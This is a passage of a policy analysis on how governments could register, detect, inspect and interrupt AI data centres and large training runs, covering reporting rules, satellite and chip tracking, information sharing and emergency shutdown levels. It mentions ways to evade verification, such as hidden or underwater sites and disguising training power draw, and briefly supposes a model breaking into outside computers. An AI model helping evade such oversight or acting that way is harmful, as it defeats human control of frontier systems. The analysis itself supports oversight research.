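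The simplest solution is for the AI Office to ask the developer. That works if the developer has told the Office about the model and answers honestly. It doesn't help with an unreported model, because the data-centre reports don't show whether a large training run took place. To find one, officials would have to start from the site and ask who was using it.

### China

China also has separate rules for models and data centres. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Measures don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer could use a very capable model internally without registering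 it under these rules.

Chinese officials learn about large data centres through energy policy. Rules issued by the National Development and Reform Commission in 2023 require an energy-conservation review before construction of most projects that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. That is an average load of about 570 kilowatts, close to the EU's reporting threshold. The review gives the authorities earlier notice of a site's location, builder and expected consumption than the EU's rules do, because European operators report energy they have already used.

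Neither procedure requires a company to state which model it will train at which site. The Chinese authorities probably know more than they would learn from these procedures alone, because the state also licenses data-centre businesses and owns the largest telecommunications companies. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of that information officials combine.

### Arguments over burden and usefulness

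The direct cost of reporting is small for companies of this size. The Bureau estimated that its 2024 proposal would take the industry 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, the most it then expected, each would spend about 333 hours, or just over eight weeks of one person's work. At $500 an hour for outside lawyers, the industry would pay $2.5 million a year. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that the computing for one training run at the threshold would cost at least $350 million. Even if the Bureau's estimate was ten times too low, a year's reports would cost the industry about 7% of one such run.

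Other drawbacks are harder to estimate. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive", and a leak could do far more damage than the paperwork. More companies would also have to report today than in 2024 unless the government raised the thresholds. Both problems are reasons to leave out details that officials don't need, such as the raw results of safety tests, but neither makes it unreasonable to require a short list of facilities.

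Smith raises a different concern in the British debate, that regulation delays access to new models. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Such delays matter to a country that depends on foreign models. But the UK had no law on frontier AI during that time, so one can't have caused the British delays. The figures also concern model releases, and a duty to report a data centre's location gives a developer little reason to keep a product out of the country.

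Some supporters of the 2024 proposal thought it required too little. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, responded to it for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Chaudhry argued that important developments could happen within days, between quarterly reports, and wanted companies to report unexpected abilities within a week. Chaudhry also proposed a confidential channel for employees, who might disagree with what their company had told the government.

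Its most important proposal for facilities was a registry of large clusters, including the individual chips in them. Data centres would report the models and numbers of their chips, their total computing power, and, promptly, any large additions. Developers would report which hardware they had used for each training run above the threshold, which would connect models to sites in a way the European reports do not. Chaudhry defined a large cluster as the original order did, counting only machines in a single data centre. A developer that joined smaller clusters in several data centres could therefore have stayed out of the registry, although the data centres' own reports might have revealed the chips.

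The American proposal would have given the government little information about the industry in 2024. The Bureau acknowledged that all or virtually all models then in use fell below its threshold for models. In hindsight the rule looks better as a warning system, because Grok 4 later passed that threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, although most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not.

Governments could find some large data centres without any reports, by using satellite pictures and permits as Epoch AI does. But Epoch AI's list is far from complete, and a satellite picture doesn't identify the tenant or show whether the chips are training a model. Existing reporting rules cover location, capacity and ownership best, which outsiders can often discover anyway. Reporting would add more if it concentrated on tenants, use and interruption.

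These facts need different kinds of report. A large tenant usually stays for months or years, so an operator could report its arrival and departure within a week, as British operators will have to do with changes to their contact details. The use of the chips can change within hours, but continuous reports of every job would be expensive and intrusive, so it would be more sensible to require a contact who can answer questions at any hour, with a deadline much shorter than the 30 days in the American proposal. The contact list could also show who can stop a particular customer's work and who can only cut the power to a hall.

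A regulator could connect the reports by giving every site a number. Operators would use it when naming their largest tenants, and developers would use it when reporting where they train and run their models. If an operator named a tenant that had reported no work at the site, officials would have a reason to ask questions. But they would not notice a gap if both companies left out the same information. Chaudhry therefore wanted chip-makers to report large sales as well, so that the government could compare their reports with those of the developers and data centres.

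## Checking facilities without relying on declarations

Companies may leave facilities out of their reports or give false figures for the ones they declare. To check for itself, a government would have to find undeclared facilities, confirm how much computing power the declared ones have, and confirm what their chips are doing. A search for hidden sites has to cover a whole country, so it depends on signs visible from a distance. Checking a site's capacity requires measurements there or a count of its equipment. To learn what the chips are doing, officials usually need records from inside the site or information from someone who works there.

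### Finding undeclared sites

The equipment that cools an AI data centre usually stands outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the institute's analysts searched pictures of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

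Small sites are harder to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, analyses what a satellite could see at sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that are very unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

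Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a very small number, and they acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis. Some larger sites are also hard to identify. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which probably puts some of them above 10 MW.

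Infrared pictures show heat directly. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips inside run constantly. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal pictures from drones to tell whether a finished building has started operating. But the pictures don't show what kind of machine produced the heat, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining them with inspections of suspect sites.

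Electricity companies' records have a similar weakness, because an AI site's consumption is high and fairly flat day and night, like that of a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of more than 10 GW. Officials can therefore use the records to list places to look at, but the list might not include a site with its own power plant.

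A state could hide a data centre in several ways. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train models on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, although maintenance would be extremely difficult. Hiding the chips in what looks like an ordinary industrial building would be easier, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention.

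Rahman says nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, which is surely right for a site like Abilene. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The American reporting proposal would have started at the upper end of that range, if the chips were H100s.

The spending and staff that a data centre requires leave evidence even if the building looks ordinary. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a hidden 100 MW site would cost about $3.8 billion. Financial investigators could look for large purchases of chips and cooling equipment, but they might not learn where the equipment went, particularly if a government had spread the purchases among many companies.

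Builders, technicians and researchers may know where an undeclared data centre is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer spread its training over many small sites, but small sites employ fewer people who might report them. Tips can also be false or out of date, so they have to be checked.

### What public researchers have found

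Two public datasets indicate how much outsiders can find without legal powers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. The researchers ran automated web searches for terms such as "H100 cluster" over successive 12-day periods, which produced more than 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted about 2,500 possible systems from these pages, and the researchers then looked for each one's chips, owner, location and starting date. They also used existing lists and had two Chinese-speaking analysts search for systems in China.

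The researchers estimate that the dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is uneven because it depends on what companies choose to publicise. The dataset includes 20 to 37% of Nvidia's H100s and H200s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Nvidia's customers often like to announce big purchases, whereas Google has little reason to publicise chips it uses itself. Coverage also varies by owner, from about 43% of Meta's reported H100s to 5% of Google's and none of Amazon's.

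Epoch AI's current list of data centres relies more on physical evidence. Its analysts find sites through news, company announcements and satellite images, then estimate capacity from permits and more detailed images. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

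A government could do better than this with access to utility records, unpublished permits and its own intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for analysing the images, while the research company SemiAnalysis sells its model to businesses. Officials repeating this work would need to train their own analysts or hire these organisations.

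### Estimating capacity from outside

Once analysts have found a site, permits can indicate its size. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list how many there are and how powerful they are. Their total power used to be a rough measure of the site's peak demand, but it is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they would need to run at full capacity. Permits also describe plans, which companies may delay or change.

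Cooling equipment shows what a company has actually installed. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that estimates a unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. At one building in Google's Omaha data centre, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit implied.

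That capacity has to cover heat from lighting and power supplies as well as computers. Epoch AI normally assumes that a Google site's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power, and that cooling capacity lies somewhere between the two. Dividing by 1.1, the midpoint, gives

210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW of IT power.

Suppose officials saw the same towers at an undeclared site and thought that it held H100s. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and Pilz and colleagues multiply chip power by 2.03 to allow for the rest of the computing hardware, which makes about 1.42 kilowatts per chip. The estimate is then

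191 MW ÷ 1.42 kW ≈ 135,000 chips.

The table accounts for Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 either way, and for uncertainty about which chips a facility contains. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Abilene, which uses newer Nvidia chips, has about 1,240 per megawatt.

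| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 137 MW | 191 MW | 268 MW |
| Number of chips, if all are H100s | 96,000 | 135,000 | 189,000 |
| H100-equivalents, at Omaha's ratio | 115,000 | 161,000 | 225,000 |
| H100-equivalents, at Abilene's ratio | 169,000 | 237,000 | 331,000 |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest. Even so, the estimate can justify inspecting a site, since almost the whole range is above the 100,000 H100s at which the American proposal would have applied. It is too imprecise to check a company's own count. If the owner declared 135,000 H100s but had 160,000, nobody could tell from the cooling towers. The calculation also assumes that AI chips use all the IT power. If half the building ran ordinary cloud services, it would hold only half as many AI chips.

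Larger mistakes are possible. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, although Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Its analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and so estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

Independent evidence helps catch such errors. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at Abilene, from sources including cooling equipment, chip numbers and company statements. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

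### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart think tracking AI chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because hidden sites may be hard to detect, distributed training lets many sites work as one, and chips come from very few factories. They accept that searching could work if only sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips mattered.

Sales records already show who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and smaller companies and unknown buyers hold the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is weak,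 because a million H100s would match the computing capacity of Abilene.

Ownership records don't show where the chips are, so several researchers have proposed a chip registry. In Scher and Thiergart's version, owners would tell a central regulator which chips they had and where, and every sale would require an update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international version, the Global Compute Supply Registry. It would work alongside chain-of-custody records, which follow each chip from the factory through every transfer, and checks on the companies that buy or use the chips. Auditors would look for gaps, and regulators could seize chips that had left the system. The aim is a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop any training run above an agreed size.

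Governments would need a reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests barring countries without internationally certified rules for frontier AI from importing advanced chips. That could persuade countries that depend on American chips, but it would have less effect on China, which increasingly makes its own.

A registry would be easier to start for new chips than for old ones. Inspectors could record new chips as they left the factory, but no central authority has tracked the millions already in use. Their owners would have to declare them, and the registry would be incomplete from the start if some didn't.

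Location checks could show whether a registered chip had moved. In the most promising method, servers in known places send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,000 km away. A slow reply is much less informative, because either distance or network congestion could have delayed it. The method can therefore show that a chip is in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in.

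Each chip also needs a secret cryptographic key to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device respond in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to prevent this. Using satellite navigation instead would require an antenna for the chip, and the chip's owner could feed it false signals.

### American legislation on chip location

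Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop people smuggling advanced chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the law took effect to require a security mechanism for exported chips, which could be a location check based on response time or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman objects that an owner who knew when an audit was coming could move the chips beforehand or bring them back. This is a serious weakness, but the wording Rehman quotes does not rule out surprise audits.

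The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia announced its own tracking software on 30 November, which makes Foster's account more believable.

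The Act has not become law. It is one of three chip-export bills in the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), according to a Swedish news report from 9 December, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). At that point, the text still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers.

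Even if Congress passes the committee's version, the requirement would apply only to chips that go abroad. Officials would learn nothing from it about chips that stay in the United States, where most of the largest known AI sites are.

### Inspections

An inspector can confirm a site's capacity much more accurately than a satellite can. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would register clusters above 16 H100s. It notes that a large data centre is immediately recognisable from inside.

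Inspectors can detect large diversions of chips by checking a random sample. Suppose an owner has declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random from the list, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 chips are gone, the chance falls to about 26%. These checks work as long as the owner can't bring the chips back for the visit or copy their serial numbers onto others. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure digital identities for the chips, and cameras and guarded exits to keep them in place between visits.

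To detect undeclared chips, inspectors could compare a site's power use with what its declared chips should need. This works best if all the chips are of one kind, because a mixture of old and new chips, or of AI and ordinary computers, makes the expected power use uncertain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that inspectors also compare data centres with their design documents, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with nuclear plants. This could help rule out hidden rooms.

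Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible each method would be and estimated how long it would take to design and introduce. The last column shows where each method would help most.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year | Finding sites, capacity |
| Satellite pictures, visible or infrared | High | Under 1 year | Finding sites |
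| Financial intelligence | High | Under 1 year | Finding sites |
| Whistleblowers, spies and interviews | High | Under 1 year | All three tasks |
| Counting chips during inspections | High | Under 1 year | Capacity |
| Monitoring entrances and perimeters | High | Under 2 years | Capacity |
| Location checks by response time | High | 2–4 years | Finding moved chips |
| Location checks by GPS or phone masts | Medium | 2–4 years | Finding moved chips |
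| Secure processor that monitors each chip | Medium | 2–5 years | Use |

A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle to a method, not that it would catch a determined cheat. They rate satellite pictures "high", though they say the pictures probably can't distinguish AI data centres from others. They also assume political support comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

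### Finding out what the chips are doing

Evidence gathered from outside a site reveals little about the model running there. Epoch AI often can't even tell who is using the chips, because developers and cloud companies keep many of their agreements secret. It lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of Google's Omaha site. Pilz and colleagues tried to match the 25 largest known training runs to the systems in their dataset. They found a plausible system for about half, but official confirmation for only a third, and the models in that third had already been announced by their developers.

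One way to check a facility is to test the operator's own records. The operator lists every job its chips have run, and inspectors, who already know how many chips there are, verify the jobs and add up the chip time they used. If the verified jobs account for nearly all the chip time available, too little remains for a large secret training run.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 29 days, or 8% of a year, for a run of 10²⁶ operations. To show that no such run took place, the operator would have to account for more than 92% of the year's chip time. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the figure is more than 99%. The method also can't rule out a secret copy of a finished model, because one copy may need only a few dozen chips, far less than 1% of the cluster.

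An operator could invent entries, so inspectors would repeat a sample of the listed jobs on other computers and compare the results. These computers would need the developer's code and possibly its model weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. For an international agreement, Scher and Thiergart want a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, which they acknowledge would be hard to provide. A government checking companies at home wouldn't need a rival state's trust, but it would still have to persuade the companies that their secrets were safe.

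Other proposals would reveal less to inspectors. Belfield describes a system in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported job, and the auditors learn only whether it was in use. Inspectors could also measure the chips' power draw, but Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily disguise its training, for example by slowing it by 20% to make it look like serving a model to users. To make this harder, they suggest that inspectors read the code once while measuring power draw, and afterwards check only whether the power draw departs from the pattern they recorded.

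Inspectors can also interview staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including claims about models and how companies develop them. But what inspectors learn depends on whom they interview. A technician who replaces faulty chips may know exactly how many there are but not which model they are training, and a researcher who does know may work in another city and never have seen the building.

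## Who may see the information, and what could go wrong

A government that collects facts about a data centre must decide who may see them. Epoch AI has already published Abilene's location, capacity, owner and tenant, so there is little point in hiding those. There is a stronger case for restricting the phone number of the person who can disconnect OpenAI's chips, because it would be far more useful to a saboteur than to a local resident. One register may therefore need different access rules for different kinds of information.

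### Four ways to share a register

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Residents and researchers can spot errors and missing sites | Nobody can take the information back |
| Register held by one regulator | Few people see the details | The details may not reach whoever handles an emergency |
| Sharing with intelligence agencies | Officials can compare entries with secret intelligence | Outsiders can't easily check how the agencies use them |
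| Sharing with allied states | Governments can follow a company or a model across borders | The government that sends the information loses control of it |

A government can publish totals and averages while keeping the figures for individual sites confidential, as the EU does with its data-centre energy reports. But totals only hide a site's figures if there are many similar sites. Britain has about 2 GW of data centre capacity, so if the published total rose by 500 MW in a year when one large AI site opened, anyone could work out that site's size.

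Sharing information with allies matters most when no single government has all the records, for example if a Chinese developer rents American chips through a Southeast Asian subsidiary and a reseller.

### Sharing inside Britain

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would automatically give GCHQ the Information Commission's registers of digital and managed service providers, but not Ofcom's list of data centre operators. *Information sharing* (2025), a government policy paper, says the registers could help GCHQ decide which providers to support first during an incident. Ofcom could probably give GCHQ its list too, because the bill lets regulators share information with other public bodies if it is relevant and proportionate to the purpose of sharing it.

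It's less clear whether the registers that go to GCHQ would include AI developers. In August, Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether "relevant digital services" include large language models and chatbots, according to the UK Parliament's list of amendments. If they do, GCHQ would also receive some developers' details.

MPs debated the sharing rules in February, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2026) records. The government wanted to let regulators share information in connection with "any other matter relating to cyber security and resilience". Ben Spencer, for the opposition, called this "remarkably broad" and asked what it was for. Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that regulators would have to consider relevance and proportionality and hold information from inspections securely. But he declined to list the permitted uses, because methods of attack vary so much. The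 committee accepted the change.

Narayan's reason is fair, but the wording lets the regulators judge for themselves how far they may go. It may also weaken another safeguard. According to the policy paper, a body that receives information needs the consent of any business identified in it before passing it on for purposes outside the regulations. The broader the permitted purposes, the less often that consent is needed. A log of every disclosure, open to an independent auditor, would limit misuse without requiring Parliament to predict every kind of attack.

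### Sharing with other countries

The bill would also let British regulators share information with authorities overseas. In June 2026 the Conservative MP Sir Iain Duncan Smith proposed forbidding this where the Secretary of State found that the receiving country could not guarantee a fair trial. According to the UK Parliament record of the debate, he was mainly worried about China, which he expected to request information almost as soon as the bill passed. He argued that such data could help a hostile state identify dissidents in Britain and pressure their families, and could serve as "a road map for a state-sponsored cyber-attack".

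The danger to dissidents depends on what is shared. A list of data centre operators names companies and their directors, so it would rarely identify a dissident, though an incident report or a customer list might. The road-map argument applies even to a list of sites, particularly if the list includes technical details.

MPs rejected the amendment by 246 votes to 162, according to UK Parliament results. But in October the government moved to limit overseas sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Telecompaper reports. That list covers 35 countries besides the UK and excludes China. A fixed list is also simpler than Duncan Smith's test, because no minister has to judge another country's courts.

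But the list leaves out some countries that matter for AI. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, names Norway and Japan among the countries with active or planned sites under OpenAI's Stargate programme. Norway is in the European Economic Area, but Japan is on neither list, so British regulators would need some other legal route to send details there.

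The United Arab Emirates is a harder case. American companies plan frontier data centres there, and one of those sites could run the same model as a site in Britain. But Duncan Smith also cited the case of Ryan Cornelius, a British citizen who has been detained in Dubai for 18 years, as a reason not to share information with countries like the UAE. An emergency exception covering only the site concerned and whom to call would be safer than giving such a country access to the whole register.

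### Would a register help attackers?

Data centres are already targets. The American Security Project calls the Iranian drone strikes on three Amazon sites in March 2026 the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. It also reports that protesters in the United States have used homemade explosives against generators and other equipment outside data centres.

A public list of addresses would add little to what a hostile state knows about the largest sites, which anyone can find in Epoch AI's data. The list could be more useful to someone looking for a smaller site, or to an attacker without satellites or analysts.

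Disclosing what a site is used for may be more dangerous than disclosing its address. Iranian state media said the March strikes were meant to establish whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work. A public register that identified a building as the place where a government ran its AI models would have singled it out from many similar ones nearby.

Details of power and water supplies are also sensitive. The American Security Project describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the systems of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. An attacker who knew that an AI site depended on a utility like that could attack the utility instead of the better-defended data centre.

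The most sensitive entry would be how to shut a site down in an emergency, since the same instructions could be used to sabotage it. A government could store them separately from the main register. If every site had a number, the main register could list its location and operator, and a second system could list emergency contacts by number only. A thief would then have to break into both. Wiring diagrams and cooling settings can stay with the operator, because officials won't be running the equipment themselves.

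Separate storage doesn't stop a dishonest official who has access to both systems. Industry surveys cited by the American Security Project found that insiders cause five times as many breaches at data centres as outsiders do, and there is no obvious reason to expect government offices to be immune. Few people should have access, and the systems should record every search.

Secrecy can also make sites less safe. The American Security Project says that companies rarely report physical intrusions to the authorities or the public, because the law generally doesn't require it, so it's hard to judge how serious the problem is. Confidential reports to a regulator would make this easier to judge without giving attackers any information.

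### Trade secrets and the complaint about secrecy

Developers and operators often try to keep their deals and resource use secret, according to the AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Oversight and Transparency Mechanisms*. The institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says they argue that disclosure could tip off competitors, threaten national security and affect negotiations over tax incentives. It wants a federal system for tracking data centres' energy and resource use because the effects cross state lines.

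The argument about competitors is convincing for some facts. If a public register showed that a developer had started a training run on 100,000 H100s on 1 May, a rival could work out that a run of 10²⁶ operations would finish around the end of the month, and time its own release to match. Rental prices, chip orders and the layout of a cluster could also be valuable to competitors. This is a good reason not to publish such facts, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator that keeps them confidential. The government could also publish some of them a year or two later, once they had lost most of their commercial value.

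A site's total electricity and water use hardly seems to be the same kind of secret. A large data centre can use up to 5 million gallons (about 19 million litres) of water a day, and its neighbours may depend on the same supply, though they don't need to know which model is running there. The argument for keeping tax incentives secret is weaker still, because taxpayers have an interest in knowing what they are paying for.

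Secrecy makes it hard for researchers to confirm who is using a site. Publishing the names of the largest tenants would help. The March strikes are a reason to exempt tenants that do military work, though people could then guess from obvious gaps in the register which sites those tenants use. It would be safer to give tenants' names to the regulator and let vetted researchers study them under confidentiality rules.

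Governments can also lack basic facts. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, told MPs in June that she had spent seven years asking how much the British government depended on Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing. She said nobody in government tracks the figure.

### A lever over companies and users

Someone who distrusts the government may worry less about leaks than about what ministers would do with a list of every large AI site and its customers. Recent British proposals give some grounds for this. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes August amendments that would let a senior minister order companies, including data centres, to stop buying from a particular supplier or to remove equipment already installed. Ministers would have to publish a notice naming the company that received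 the order, but not the supplier, and would have no duty to send the supplier a copy. Liz Lloyd, the cybersecurity minister, defended the powers as a way to act before a threat materialises.

A supplier that doesn't know about an order can't easily challenge it. If ministers also knew which AI developers rented space at which sites, they would know which landlord or cloud company to pressure. That pressure might be proper in an emergency, but ministers could also use it to punish a developer that had criticised the government.

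But governments can put pressure on AI companies without a facility register. Onwurah mentioned the US government's decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Officials didn't need a list of data centres for that, because they could deal directly with the developer. A register adds most to a government's power over less well-known companies, such as small developers and the resellers that rent to them.

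The register would hold much more personal information if it included ordinary users. Know-your-customer records can contain home addresses and nationalities, and the requests people send to a chatbot can reveal their politics or health. An overseer of frontier AI generally needs neither. Limiting tenant reports to customers with enough computing power for frontier work would keep almost all ordinary users out of the register.

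Audits can discourage other kinds of misuse. Duncan Smith's amendment would have required an annual report to Parliament on which countries the Secretary of State had ruled out. A similar report could give the number and purpose of searches of the register. Some of this would have to remain secret where intelligence agencies are involved, but Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee could review the secret part. Another amendment in the same debate proposed this arrangement for a review of foreign cyber threats.

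### Would companies build elsewhere?

Companies choose sites largely for their electricity. The American Security Project describes power supply as the biggest constraint on building data centres, and cites an estimate that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. A company that has secured several hundred megawatts is unlikely to give them up to avoid filling in a short form. The form might influence a company that is already comparing countries with spare power, but tax, electricity prices and construction speed would probably matter much more.

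A foreign company that rents chips in Britain might switch to a provider in another country if it learned that an intelligence agency would receive its name. Heim and Egan raised the same concern about American customer checks. The risk is greater for rules on tenants than for rules on sites, because customers can move more easily than buildings. Similar rules in several countries would reduce the risk. So would clear limits on who sees tenants' names, because a customer may accept disclosure to a regulator but not to an unspecified number of foreign governments.

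### What an authority needs before an emergency

In an emergency, an authority may not have time to wait for an answer. A large training run could finish within the 30 days that the American reporting proposal allowed for answers. The authority therefore needs to know in advance whom to call and what that person can do.

| Fact | Needed in advance? | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Location, operator and approximate capacity | Yes | The public, for large sites |
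| Owner of the chips and largest tenants | Yes | Regulator and emergency team |
| A contact who answers at any hour, and a deputy | Yes | Emergency team |
| What each contact can interrupt, and how quickly | Yes | Emergency team |
| Other sites running the same model | Yes | Emergency team |
| Yearly energy and water use | No | The public |
| Records of jobs, chip serial numbers | No | Regulator, on request |
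| Model weights and code | No | Inspectors, under strict conditions |
| Names and conversations of individual users | No | Investigators, with a court's permission |

Operators would need a duty to keep job records, even if they don't routinely send them to anyone, so that the records are available when someone asks. A company that deletes these records after a week can't explain a month later what its chips were doing.

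Britain may soon have a suitable team to hold the emergency entries. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced on 12 October that the government would set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said it could not rely solely on developers to manage the risks. Such a team would need the contact list, but not the tax records or corporate filings that a regulator might use to check the list.

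The people on the list must also be able to recognise a genuine call. Business Quarter points out that real warnings about cyber incidents can contain instructions that look like fraud. A night-shift engineer would be right to be suspicious if a supposed official called and demanded that a data hall shut down at once. One clause that MPs debated in June would have led to rules requiring secure communication channels and regular emergency exercises at AI data centres. Exercises would also show whether the register was still accurate, because officials who rang the listed numbers would find out if a contact had left the company.

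## Whether a facility's work can be interrupted in practice

An engineer who accepts that an emergency call is genuine still has to know what to switch off. The options range from suspending one user's account to cutting power to a whole campus. A narrower stop disrupts fewer uninvolved people, but the authority needs better information to order it and usually needs help from the company that runs the model.

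### Levels of interruption

The times in this table are rough estimates for companies that have prepared. Others could take much longer.

| Level | Who can act | Likely time | What else stops | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Developer, or a cloud company that sells access | Seconds to minutes | The customer's other work with the model | Restore the account |
| Model version | Developer, and any other company that hosts it | Minutes to hours | Every product built on that version | Reload the weights and reopen access |
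| Job | Tenant, or the cloud company | Minutes | Little, if the job has its own chips | Resume from the last saved copy |
| Cluster | Whoever manages the machines | Minutes | Every other job on the cluster | Restart the machines and reload the jobs |
| Whole site | Site operator | Under an hour to several hours | All tenants' work | Restart cooling, network and machines, over hours or days |
| Power supply | Utility, or whoever runs an on-site plant | Minutes | Everything without another source of power | Restore the supply, then restart the site |

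The US government has already used the narrowest level, when it withdrew foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

A training job is the easiest kind of large workload to interrupt. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and whatever else they need to resume. If they save one every hour, a sudden stop loses at most an hour's work from a run that may last a month. By contrast, customers notice within seconds when a company stops serving a model.

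An authority could also have a model slowed down or restricted. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, lists such measures, including slowing a model's answers, running it on fewer chips, setting tighter limits on users and removing a particular ability. If a model started breaking into outside computers, for example, its developer might cut off its internet access but let it keep answering questions.

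### Why a stop may be incomplete

Stopping every machine at a site may not stop the model. A popular model runs as many copies, often at several sites, and companies design their services to keep running if one site fails. Automatic failover software detects when a site stops responding, sends its requests elsewhere, and may start new copies on spare chips. This helps customers when a cable breaks, but it can also defeat a stop order that covers only one site.

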